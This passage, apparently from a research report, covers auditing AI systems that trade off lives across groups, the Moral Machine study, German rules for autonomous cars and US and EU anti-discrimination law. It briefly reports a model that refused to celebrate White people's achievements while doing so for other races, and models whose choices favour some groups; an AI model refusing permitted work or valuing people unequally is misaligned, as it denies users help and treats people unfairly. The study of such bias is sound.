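The software sends an ambulance to callers in group A when doing so would prevent 4 expected deaths per 100 callers, but to callers in group B only when it would prevent 5. The auditor can get this exchange rate directly from the software's decisions, without fitting a curve.

Each call should state the risk of death, because a person's group can be evidence of that risk. Chest pain is usually more alarming in a 75-year-old than in a 25-year-old, so software that values both lives equally may still respond faster to the older caller. If both versions of the call state the same risk, any remaining gap in response is harder to attribute to a difference in risk.

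Pairs also make small gaps easier to detect. Suppose the software treats both callers alike in 960 of 1,000 pairs, favours group A in 30 and favours group B in 10. If it favoured neither group overall, a split at least that uneven would occur in only about one audit in 450. But the two groups' rates differ by only 2 percentage points, and an auditor comparing 1,000 unrelated callers from each group could easily miss that gap.

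The auditor has to repeat every pair in different words. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this well, presenting options in both orders, phrasing the same question several ways and using random labels. It found that several rankings together predict a model's choices better than any single ranking. The auditor should therefore report the range of results as well as the average. If half the wordings favour group A by 10 points and the other half favour group B by 10, the average gap is zero even though each caller's wording favours one group by 10 points.

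The audit's format should also match how the system is used. Khan and colleagues had models assess job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Comparing two letters side by side gave significantly different results from rating each letter separately on three of the six cultural dimensions tested. If dispatch software handles one call at a time, the auditor should submit the two versions of a call separately.

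**Cues to group membership.** Callers rarely state their race, but a name, an address or a way of speaking can suggest it. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares three versions of each dilemma: one with no demographic information, one with an explicit label, and one in which the model must work out the person's group from a logic puzzle. This can expose a model that treats groups equally only when the label is explicit. Names and addresses would be better cues for auditing dispatch software because they are more typical of emergency calls than logic puzzles are.

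**Pressure from the context.** Real requests often contain opinions that push towards one answer. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tests a cue in favour of one option and then a matching cue in favour of the other. In one example, a model chose a public-housing area over a wealthier one 86% of the time, or odds of about 6 to 1. A survey cue in favour of the wealthier area brought the odds close to even. The matching cue in favour of public housing also lowered them, to 2 to 1. Testing only one cue would not have shown that both moved the model towards the wealthier area.

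The Center for AI Safety excludes refusals when it calculates its rankings, which is reasonable for ranking countries. But in a deployed system, refusals are outcomes too, and a model that refuses one group's requests more often gives that group less help, even if it treats every group equally when it does answer.

An auditor cannot tell from these measurements which gaps are mistakes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) makes this point about its own tests, which can show that a model answers differently about an immigrant and a citizen but not which answer is correct. A company that wanted compensation to follow local incomes would expect higher figures for Europe than for Africa, while a company that had promised every user the same amount would have to treat that difference as a fault. Before testing, the auditor needs to know which rule the system is supposed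 to follow.

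## What rules exist for machines that choose between people?

An auditor who finds that a system favours one group needs a rule to judge that result by. Germany has one for self-driving cars, and it forbids a preference that people expressed in the largest survey on the subject. The rules for general-purpose language models are much vaguer.

### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.6 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories for *The Moral Machine experiment*. Their website showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash. The car could stay on course or swerve, and each choice would kill a different group of one to five characters. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, usually for 13 dilemmas in a row.

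The researchers varied nine features of the dilemmas, including the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status. For each feature, they calculated how much more likely people were to spare one kind of character than the other, averaging over everything else in the scene. For age, the difference was 0.49 in favour of the young. When one group is young and the other old, the two probabilities add to 1, so people spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

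People also tended to spare executives over homeless people, fit people over less fit people, and women over men. These preferences were clear, but weaker than the preference for sparing the young.

None of these figures shows how many people in one group respondents would sacrifice to save one person in another. The 75%, for example, shows only how often people favoured the young. Someone who uses age only to break ties would save one child over one pensioner, and so would someone who would sacrifice five pensioners for the child.

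### Differences between countries

About 493,000 visitors gave details such as their age, income, gender and religion. None of these made a difference of 0.1 or more to any of the nine preferences or reversed its direction. Men and women both favoured female characters, for example, but women did so more strongly.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters:

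| Cluster | Examples | Preference for the young | Preference for higher status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Between the other two | Between the other two |
| Eastern | Japan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker | Much weaker |
| Southern | Latin America, France | Much stronger | Much stronger |

The comparison is relative, so a weaker preference for the young in the Eastern cluster doesn't mean that people there favoured the old.

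A carmaker that used separate values for each cluster would have to change its cars' values at some borders. Spain is in the Western cluster and France is in the Southern one, so a car driven from Spain into France would give more weight to young people and people of high status after crossing the border.

The preference for high-status characters was also stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral views. Country-specific values could give homeless people the least protection where inequality is greatest.

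Pooling the answers is also difficult because the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If every respondent counts equally, the country with the most respondents has over 4,000 times the influence of the country with the fewest. Weighting countries equally would instead give each respondent in the smallest sample over 4,000 times the influence of one in the largest.

### Problems with the method

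Visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and say their sample probably resembles internet-connected people who are interested in driverless cars. Such a sample might help a company predict what its first customers will accept, but it leaves out many of the pedestrians who will encounter the cars.

In the dilemmas, visitors also knew who everyone was and who would die, whereas a real car has to estimate both. Answers can change when the outcome is uncertain. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of the debate, describes research in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not that led to the best outcome.

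Perhaps the most damaging objection is that visitors couldn't ask for equal treatment. In a 2020 reply in *Nature*, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that people given that option overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore age, gender and status. GPT-4o did something similar when Khan and colleagues let it answer "No preference" about whose life to save.

The original answers may still show which way people lean when they have to choose. But a car can stay neutral by braking in its lane or choosing at random, so the answers people give when neutrality is an option are a better guide to how they want it to behave.

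Later research gives some support to the finding that countries differ. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* compared people in the UK and Japan and found that Japanese respondents had a much stronger preference for protecting pedestrians. But in the Moral Machine data, that preference was about equally strong in all three clusters. A carmaker that relied on the clusters could therefore miss a difference between two countries.

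*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reanalyzed the answers of 51,122 people who had completed all 13 dilemmas to see how closely each person followed established ethical theories. It left out social status, gender and fitness because the theories it tested don't distinguish between people on those grounds.

The same survey that supports sparing children also supports sparing executives over homeless people, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants cars to follow public opinion. A company that adopts the first preference and rejects the second needs a reason other than public opinion, and must then check whether that reason also counts against the first.

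### The German rules

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister appointed in 2016, published 20 rules. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. In unavoidable accidents, rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution).

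The table compares the commission's rules with the nine Moral Machine preferences, which are listed in the order of strength given in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*.

| Whom or what people favoured | The commission's position |
|---|---|
| Humans over animals | Required |
| More lives over fewer | May be justifiable as general programming |
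| Young over old | Prohibited |
| Law-abiding people over lawbreakers | No specific rule |
| Higher status over lower | Probably prohibited, though rule 9 doesn't name status |
| Fit over less fit | Prohibited |
| Women over men | Prohibited |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Cars must not sacrifice people who played no part in creating the risk |
| Staying on course over swerving | No specific rule |

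The commission drew on a 2006 judgment by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats them as mere instruments.

Awad and colleagues warn that a government with such a rule will have to explain it and will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children. If the backlash puts people off cars that are safer than human drivers, more people could die, including children. This is a reason to explain the rule well before the first such crash, but only a weak reason to drop it.

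A better argument for favouring children is that everyone is young once, so a rule that protects the young, unlike one that favours women or executives, could treat everybody alike over a whole lifetime. But people who are already 80 when the rule begins would bear the extra risk without ever having had the benefit.

Germany turned the guideline into law in 2021 by adding it to its Road Traffic Act. The Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, Gesetze im Internet, 2003, last amended May 2026) requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the vehicle can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weight the lives further by personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale").

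The government gave its reasons in the bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which cites the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. The bill mentions age, sex, and physical or mental condition only as examples, so the ban presumably also covers race and social status. The government chose an abstract rule because it thought any list of specific dilemmas would be incomplete.

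A 2022 European Union regulation similarly prohibits automated vehicles from discriminating by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable, according to Comeniusblog's *Top priority*, an article from a Slovak law faculty. Germany now also accepts vehicles approved under that regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, setting common safety requirements and a shared way to test whether vehicles meet them.

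### Numbers of people

A ban on weighting people by their characteristics leaves open whether a car may kill one person to save five. The commission accepted that programming a car in advance to minimise casualties could be justifiable, because nobody knows at that point who the victims will be. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand. In the Technical University of Munich's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a commission member contrasted such programming with shooting down a hijacked plane, which carries real people who can be identified. The Constitutional Court had ruled out shooting down such a plane even if it is heading for a larger number of people.

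However, the commission also refused to let cars "offset" lives against each other in an emergency, even to save several people by sacrificing one. These two positions are hard to combine, because software that minimises casualties offsets lives in emergencies. The commission suggested that the answer might differ when everyone involved is already in danger, but its members couldn't agree and called for more research.

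The Act requires a system designed to avoid and reduce harm, which favours saving the larger group, but it has no explicit rule about the number of people harmed.

The vaccination argument also has a condition attached. The commission said that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Suppose there are as many cyclists as pedestrians, and three possible software updates would change their yearly risk of death:

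| Update | Pedestrians, deaths per million | Cyclists, deaths per million | Equal reduction? | Everyone safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −3 | Yes | Yes |
| B | −6 | −1 | No | Yes |
| C | −9 | +1 | No | No |

Update C prevents the most deaths, and update A the fewest. A strict reading of the commission's condition allows only A. A looser reading, in which everyone only has to gain, also allows B. The looser reading seems more sensible, because almost no real update would reduce everyone's risk by exactly the same amount. It still rules out C.

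### Probabilities of injury

A car can treat people differently by age without giving their lives different values. Suppose it must hit one of two pedestrians at the same speed, and that such a collision would kill 10% of 30-year-olds but 30% of 80-year-olds. Over 1,000 such emergencies:

- always hitting the younger person causes 100 deaths
- choosing at random causes 200
- always hitting the older person causes 300

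Software that counts every life equally and minimises expected deaths would always hit the younger person, using age to estimate the risk of death, not to weight lives. It is unclear whether German law allows this. The Act bans "weighting" by age and physical constitution, the characteristics the government named, but an estimate of risk isn't obviously a weight.

If the law allows the estimate, the car systematically endangers younger people because they are more likely to survive. If it doesn't, the car can't use information that could prevent 100 of those 200 deaths. An ambulance dispatcher faces less of a conflict, since sending help first to the caller in greater danger doesn't injure anyone else.

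### Risk in ordinary driving

Most of the risk a car creates comes from ordinary decisions, such as how fast to drive or how much room to leave a cyclist. Moving a little to the left can make the cyclist safer and an oncoming motorcyclist less safe, though neither is likely to be hurt. Awad and colleagues point out that cars will have to divide risk among people in this way even when no crash is imminent.

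The German ban fits these decisions poorly because it applies when danger to one life or another is unavoidable. If a company set each car's everyday caution according to its owner's income, as in the driving example, the cars would treat everyone alike in the final second before a crash, but poorer owners' cars would reach that second more often. The company might not break this clause, though other laws could prohibit the practice.

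The commission addressed one kind of shifted risk by saying that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't. It also said that a car's users have no duty to sacrifice themselves for others. If a car can save its passenger only by hitting someone on the pavement, the first principle seems to forbid doing so. The principle is less helpful when the other person is a cyclist or another driver, who also takes part in traffic.

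The rule is also limited to vehicles that can drive without a driver in an approved area. The Act's separate requirements for automated cars with a driver contain no equivalent ban, so the rule does not cover a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's, which relies on the person behind the wheel.

Treating people equally doesn't determine how cautious a car should be. A company could value every life at $14 million or at $14,000 without weighting anyone by personal characteristics. The commission required automated driving to cause less harm than human driving, but it didn't say how many minutes of delay a further reduction in risk is worth.

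### What developers have written

Developers of general-purpose models can't list every choice a model might face, so they write broader principles. OpenAI publishes its principles in a document called the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, the company asks models to apply consistent standards to similar cases and not to discriminate based on protected traits.

That passage comes close to a rule about unequal valuation. A model that would save one Japanese person rather than several Americans, in otherwise similar cases, isn't applying a consistent standard. But the passage is about fairness in general, and it doesn't define when two cases are similar enough or how large a gap between groups would count as a failure.

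Anthropic addresses the issue slightly more directly. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" among the values Claude should consider when a request might cause harm. Anthropic also bars businesses that build on Claude from using it to discriminate illegally against their users.

The German law prohibits weighting outright, whereas Anthropic asks Claude to balance equal treatment against other values. One of those values, protecting vulnerable groups, could conflict with equal treatment. If Claude is helping a charity divide a grant between two towns, one much poorer, equal treatment might mean giving the same amount per person, while protecting the vulnerable might mean giving more to the poorer town. Both are reasonable, and the constitution leaves the choice to Claude's judgment.

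A written principle also doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. A developer could publish a good rule on equal treatment without knowing that its model breaks it.

### What US agencies may buy

The US government has tried to influence models through its purchases. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" from the large language models that federal agencies buy.

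Two of the order's complaints are about how models treat or value people. The first is that one model refused to celebrate the achievements of White people but did so for people of other races. The second is about another model's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which weighs one harm against another.

The requirements are mostly about bias in general. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not *intentionally* build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A developer that deliberately trained a model to value one race's lives more highly would probably break this rule. If the same preference emerged unintentionally from training data, the rule might not apply, though the effect on people would be the same.

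The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with guidance telling agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from vendors, such as a model's acceptable use policy and a summary of its training and limitations. Under the order, vendors can also meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing material such as system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request.

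Disclosure works well for a bias that someone wrote down, but it is much less useful for exchange rates that a model learned in training, because they appear in no instruction or policy. An agency that wanted a model to help rank disaster victims for aid would learn more by testing it with paired applications.

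## May a system lawfully value harms differently by race, sex, age or disability?

In the United States and the European Union, an employer usually may not treat someone worse because of race or sex, even if accurate statistics about the group support the decision. A separate value of a statistical life (VSL) for women or for Black people would break that rule wherever it applies. Legislators allow more differences by age and have written special rules about the value of disabled people's lives. No clear rule covers some of the other harms that an AI system might weigh.

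The law restricts treating people differently because of certain traits, such as race or sex, called protected characteristics. Such treatment is called disparate treatment in the United States and direct discrimination in Europe. A neutral rule that burdens one group more than others raises the separate question of disparate impact.

### When the average is true

In the early 1970s, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made female employees pay 14.84% more than male employees into its pension fund for the same monthly benefit, because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

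Nobody disputed that women live longer than men on average. But Title VII protects "any individual", and many women die younger than the average man. Such a woman would have taken home less pay throughout her career without receiving a longer pension in return. The Court asked whether the employer would have treated the person differently but for her sex, and it plainly would have.

The department argued that men would otherwise subsidise women's pensions. The Court replied that all group insurance involves such subsidies. Unmarried workers help to pay for the pensions of married ones, and fit people help to pay for unfit ones. The department also could not defend charging women more by showing that they cost more, because Title VII has no such defence. If accurate cost predictions were enough, an employer could use life-expectancy tables to pay one race less than another.

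Arizona instead let its employees save part of their wages with an insurer from a state-approved list and take a monthly income for life at retirement. Every insurer on the list paid women less per month than men with the same savings. Education Week (1983) reported that Nathalie Norris, a state employee, would have received $320 a month, compared with $354 for a man.

In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the state argued that the two pensions were worth about the same in total because women would collect the smaller payments for longer. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because it assumes that an employer may use sex to predict how long someone will live. The Court also found it irrelevant that outside insurers had drawn up the tables. An employer that can't find a provider willing to treat its staff equally must supply the benefit itself or not offer it. A court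 would probably reach the same conclusion about an employer that bought an AI system with separate values for different groups built in.

Suppose a warehouse's robots can slow down near workers, which removes a 1-in-100,000 yearly risk of death for each worker and costs the employer $100 per worker. The software uses a value of a statistical life of $12 million for men and $9 million for women, roughly the ratio in civilian wage studies. The protection is then worth $120 for a man and $90 for a woman, so the robots slow down only near men. Both figures could be accurate averages, but a woman who would have paid $200 for the protection still works beside faster robots because of her sex. *Manhart* forbids that kind of treatment.

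Both rulings have limits. In *Manhart*, the Court said an employer could give every retiree an equal sum and let each buy a pension on the open market, even though women might get less for their money. In *Norris*, it added that insurers themselves could keep selling annuities priced by sex, since Title VII covers employers.

### Insurance in Europe

A 2004 European Union directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services required member countries to end sex-based premiums and benefits in new insurance contracts. It also allowed countries to keep proportionate differences where sex was a determining factor in the risk and the insurer had accurate data. Belgium used this exemption for life insurance, and a consumer group, Test-Achats, challenged it.

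The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, defended the exemption by questioning whether men and women were in comparable situations, since their risks can differ. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that comparability depends on the purpose of the law in question. The directive was meant to give both sexes the same premiums, so the Court considered their situations comparable and found that an exemption with no end date worked against this goal. The exemption became invalid on 21 December 2012, according to a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency.

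This reasoning is narrower than *Manhart*'s. The European judges held legislators to their own goal but let them move towards it gradually. The judges did not say that accurate statistics can never justify a difference, and their ruling concerned only sex.

### Age and disability

The argument in *Manhart* would work just as well for age, because many 70-year-olds outlive many 50-year-olds, but legislators and judges have chosen to treat age differently.

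In US constitutional law, the difference appears in how hard the government has to work to justify itself. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, quote Justice Gorsuch's summary of the levels:

| Basis of the distinction | Level of review | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Race, colour, national origin | Strict scrutiny | A compelling purpose and a closely fitted rule |
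| Sex | Intermediate scrutiny | An important purpose and a rule substantially related to it |
| Most other traits, including age and disability | Rational basis | A legitimate purpose and a reasonable link to it |

A federal agency that used a lower VSL for Black people would almost certainly lose in court. EPA's abandoned discount for older people would have had a good chance of surviving a constitutional challenge.

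Statutes add protection for age, but it has gaps. The main US law on age discrimination at work covers only people aged 40 and over, and it lets employers favour older workers over younger ones. The EU's directive on age and disability covers employment but not goods and services. In 2008 the European Commission proposed to fill that gap, but the proposal needs the agreement of every member state's government and has stalled.

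Disability differs from the other traits because some US rules deal directly with how to value a life. These rules usually target the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year with an illness or disability as less. Suppose a treatment adds ten years to the lives of two patients, one in full health and one with a disability that lowers each year's value to 0.6. The treatment produces 10 QALYs for the first patient and 6 for the second. An insurer that pays up to $100,000 per QALY would spend up to $1 million to treat the first patient and $600,000 to treat the second.

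The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, to use such a threshold in deciding what to cover. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a broader rule that barred health programmes receiving federal money from denying or limiting care with a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of a disability. The rule concerns the years a treatment adds, so a hospital can still count pain relief as a benefit.

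An AI triage system could break this rule if it used disabled people's own survey answers to set a separate value of a statistical life (VSL) for them, and that value were lower than other people's. The rule's ban on discounts would not apply to a higher value, which could result because sick people will often pay more for extra healthy time.

### Pricing injuries by race and sex

US courts have long let damages for injuries vary by the victim's race and sex. When someone is too badly hurt to work, an expert estimates the lost earnings from government tables of wages, working lives and life expectancy. Each table is available for the whole population or split by race and sex, according to Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship.

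Using earnings tables split by race and sex can nearly double an award for lost wages. *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2019) cites a comparison of two 20-year-olds with the same education and injury. The split tables give a White man $2.28 million in lost wages and a Black woman $1.24 million. In a 2009 survey of forensic economists, 92% said they would consider sex when projecting an injured child's earnings, and 44% said they would consider race.

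Defenders of the split tables say that damages should replace what the victim would really have earned, and that the labour market causes the gap, not the table. That is hard to fault as an account of compensation, but damages also give companies a reason to be careful, and a company that pays less for injuring Black children has less reason to protect them. In 2019, the California Legislature found that the tables particularly harm children of colour, who are more exposed to pollution from factories in low-income areas.

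James McMillan lost the use of his legs and part of the use of his arms when a New York City ferry crashed. An advisory jury recommended an award of $18.3 million, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. The trial evidence included statistics suggesting that African Americans with spinal injuries die sooner than other people with the same injuries. If the court had accepted those statistics, the city would have paid for fewer years of care.

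In *McMillan v. City of New York* (2008), Judge Jack Weinstein refused to use race-based life expectancy figures, partly because much of the racial gap reflects income and neighbourhood. Black residents of prosperous parts of New York City lived as long as White Americans nationally. He also reasoned that a judge who relies on a racial table acts for the state, so that use must satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The court instead used figures for men of all races, which kept sex in the calculation even though men also die younger than women.

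A later case, *G.M.M. v. Kimpson*, applied the same reasoning to earnings. Experts had used the average education and pay of Hispanic Americans to predict a low income for an injured child. The court told them to use the characteristics of the child and the family instead (PropertyCasualty360, 2022).

These are trial-court decisions, which other courts don't have to follow. Weiss, in an essay on race-norming, notes that only a handful of courts have considered whether the practice is constitutional, mostly because plaintiffs have tacitly accepted the tables. Yuracko and Avraham (2018), in *Valuing Black Lives*, argue that race-norming is unconstitutional and that the same arguments would probably rule out tables split by sex.

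Since 2020, the California Civil Code has provided that damages for lost earnings "shall not be reduced based on race, ethnicity, or gender". This rule wouldn't have helped McMillan, whose dispute was about life expectancy and the cost of care. It also doesn't specify which earnings table to use instead. If the men's table gives $2 million and the women's $1.4 million, a combined table might give $1.7 million, which raises a woman's award but lowers a man's.

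The fund that compensated families after the September 11 attacks estimated every victim's remaining working life from the figures for men, which were higher, so the estimate didn't vary by sex or race. *Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2004) reports that awards still ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million because the fund counted lost wages. Income isn't a protected characteristic, so the government could openly base awards on salary even though it wouldn't base them on race.

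The *Fair Calculations in Civil Damages Act*, a U.S. Senate bill (2025), would stop federal courts from using race or sex to project earnings, but it only calls for a study on age and disability. The bill was still in committee five months after its introduction, according to Congress.wiki (2025). Experts still use race-based earnings data across most of the country, according to *Reconsidering the Use of Race-Based Norms in Estimating Future Earnings Capacity*.

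### Scores adjusted by race

The same issue arose when the National Football League (NFL) agreed to compensate retired players for brain injuries. Players had to show cognitive decline on a set of tests, and examiners could compare each score with the score expected of a healthy person of the same race. The expected scores for Black players were lower.

Suppose examiners expect a score of 50 from White players and 44 from Black players, and a player qualifies if he scores at least 10 points below the expected score. If a White player and a Black player both score 38, the White player is 12 points below and qualifies, while the Black player is only 6 points below and gets nothing.

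Two Black former players sued the NFL in 2020. A judge dismissed the suit in 2021, but the league and the players' lawyers then agreed to stop adjusting for race, and the court approved the change in 2022. The case is weak precedent because no court ruled that the adjustment was unlawful.

Employers have a much clearer rule. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to adjust the results of employment tests, or use different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This banned a practice from the 1980s, when many state employment agencies ranked job applicants only against others of their own race. A Black applicant at the 70th percentile of Black test-takers got the same reported score as a White applicant at the 70th percentile of White test-takers, which raised the scores of Black and Hispanic applicants.

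The NFL's adjustment hurt Black people, while the employment agencies' adjustment helped them. The 1991 ban covers adjustments in either direction, so an employer can't defend separate cut-offs by showing that they favour a disadvantaged group.

US courts have moved the same way on race more generally, which matters to developers who want to correct a racial gap in a model. Banks and colleagues describe an employer whose screening model selects White applicants far more often than Black ones. If the employer retrains the model on reweighted data to narrow the gap, a court could treat that as racial discrimination too. They base this on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better on it. Some scholars disagree, arguing that removing bias from a model doesn't classify anyone by race.

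A uniform valuation avoids this problem. If the warehouse raised its value of a statistical life for women from $9 million to $12 million, the figure it uses for men, no worker could complain of worse treatment because of sex.

### Public and private deployers

Whether any of this law applies depends on who deploys the system and for what. The US Constitution's equal protection guarantee binds governments but not private companies, which are governed by statutes. Most of these statutes cover one area, such as jobs, housing or credit. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, describes each as naming certain characteristics and forbidding decisions that disadvantage people because of them. No US statute covers every decision that trades one person's harm against another's.

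| Use of separate values | Main limits in the United States | Main limits in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A city's software sends ambulances | Constitution, strictest on race, and disability statutes | Race directive, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights where EU law applies |
| An employer's robots slow near some workers | Title VII, and separate statutes on disability and on workers aged 40 and over | Employment directives on race, sex, age and disability |
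| A carmaker sets caution by type of buyer | Race, under a civil rights law on contracts that dates from 1866, and some state laws on businesses | Directives on race and sex in goods and services |
| A car divides risk between pedestrians | No federal discrimination statute clearly applies | Rules on vehicles, including Germany's ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics |

Pedestrians are in the weakest position because they have no relationship with the company whose software controls how close the car passes. A buyer, by contrast, has a contract with the carmaker, and a worker has an employer. An injured pedestrian could still sue for negligence, and a jury would probably be appalled to learn that the software assigned a lower value to people of the victim's race. That prospect is a strong practical deterrent, but a suit would come only after the injury, and the jury would learn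 of the valuation only if someone found it.

Anti-discrimination law is unusually broad in health care. The Affordable Care Act bars federally funded health programmes from discriminating by race, sex, age or disability, and in 2024 HHS applied this rule to software that supports decisions about patients. Swisher notes, however, that HHS declined to explicitly address proxies for these traits.

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks emergency calls, triages patients, screens job applicants, or assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. Developers must check these systems' data for bias that could lead to discrimination already prohibited by EU law. The Act therefore relies on the equality directives and the Charter to define discrimination, and it has the same gaps. An insurer could price life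 cover by age and still comply with the Act, but pricing it by sex would break the rule from *Test-Achats*.

Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed here. The delay would not suspend the equality directives, which apply whether or not software makes the decision. The Act leaves most vehicle software to separate vehicle safety rules, so it adds little to the driving example.

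### Does it help if the group chose the figure?

A defender of separate values could say that a lower figure for women is not a stereotype, because it is based on what women said they wanted in a survey, unlike a pension fund's prediction of how long women will live.

*Norris* gives this argument little support. Arizona's employees chose to join the plan, and women could have taken their savings as a lump sum on the same terms as men. The Supreme Court called both facts irrelevant, since an employer can't excuse one discriminatory benefit by also offering fair ones. The cases do differ, because Norris never asked for a smaller pension, while the $9 million average came from women's own answers. But a woman in the warehouse never asked for faster robots, and her employer applied other women's answers to her because she is a woman.

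Oregon had a similar experience in 1992, when the federal government rejected its new plan for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state had ranked treatments partly by a telephone survey in which residents rated life with various symptoms and limitations. The government found that the ranking valued disabled people's lives less, which conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The answers came mostly from people without the disabilities in question, so the case doesn't settle whether the plan would have been rejected if disabled people had supplied them. It does show that a forbidden discount doesn't become lawful just because it reflects public opinion recorded in a survey.

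Letting each person choose is legally much safer. If the employer offered every worker either slower robots or $100 in cash, more men than women might choose the slower robots, but each worker would get what they picked, regardless of sex. Workplace safety law might still forbid the employer from paying workers to give up a protection. A company can usually respect people's own valuations lawfully by asking each person, but it runs into legal trouble when it uses their group's average instead.

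### Postcodes and other proxies

A designer could have the software value harms by postcode instead of race. In a segregated city, this might affect people in much the same way, but the legal question would be very different.

A designer who picks postcodes in order to give Black residents a lower value is still discriminating intentionally. But US constitutional law generally treats the choice as neutral if the designer picked postcodes because they predict incomes or repair costs, even knowing that Black residents would do worse. The Supreme Court drew this line in 1979, when it required proof that a government had acted "because of" the harm to a group and not just "in spite of" it.

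Machine learning makes that proof harder to find, because a model can reconstruct race from shopping habits, bank accounts and addresses without anyone intending it. Banks and colleagues think courts would probably not count this as a racial classification. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software and got none of them. A court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but Swisher reports that his claims based on the software's effects were still pending in September 2026.

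Swisher proposes a test that doesn't depend on intent. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one fact reveals about another:

mutual information = uncertainty about race before seeing the postcode − uncertainty that remains afterwards

In a city that is half Black and half White, the uncertainty about a person's race is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Suppose the city has two postcodes of equal size. If one is 90% Black and the other 90% White, knowing a person's postcode removes about 0.53 bits of that uncertainty. If those majorities are 60%, it removes only about 0.03 bits. Under Swisher's proposal, a court would presume discrimination if the reduction exceeded some threshold.

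The test would flag software that uses a proxy for race. It would also flag a city's use of postcodes to send more help to a polluted district, so a deployer would need a chance to rebut the presumption. Someone would also have to choose the threshold, since there is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.1 bits to 0.3. No US statute has adopted the test.

The values that language models pick up in training are harder to classify than postcodes. Suppose a dispatch model sends help sooner when a caller is described as Asian than when the same caller is described as White. An auditor's matched pairs, which differ only in race, come close to showing whether the system would have treated the person differently but for race, which is the test in *Manhart*. That could be strong evidence against an employer under Title VII. A plaintiff suing a city under the Constitution would also have to show a discriminatory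 purpose, unless a court treated the model's use of the word "White" as a racial classification in itself. A city that kept using the model after seeing the audit would find it harder to plead ignorance, though knowing about the harm would not by itself prove that the city intended it.

European judges have been more willing to examine whether treating people differently by where they live is ethnic discrimination. In a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, an electricity company hung its meters six or seven metres up, where residents could hardly read them. Elsewhere it hung them below two metres. The company said it wanted to stop tampering. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had. The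 Court also held that the complainant, a shopkeeper who wasn't Roma, could rely on the race directive because the practice harmed her along with her neighbours.

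## Can a neutral valuation be unlawful because of its effects?

A valuation that applies to everyone alike can still be unlawful. Under US employment and housing law, a company may be liable for disparate impact if a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. The federal government has been trying to end this kind of liability since April 2025, while several states have strengthened it. But if a company changes a neutral rule to help one racial group, people from another group may sue it for intentional discrimination.

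### Three steps

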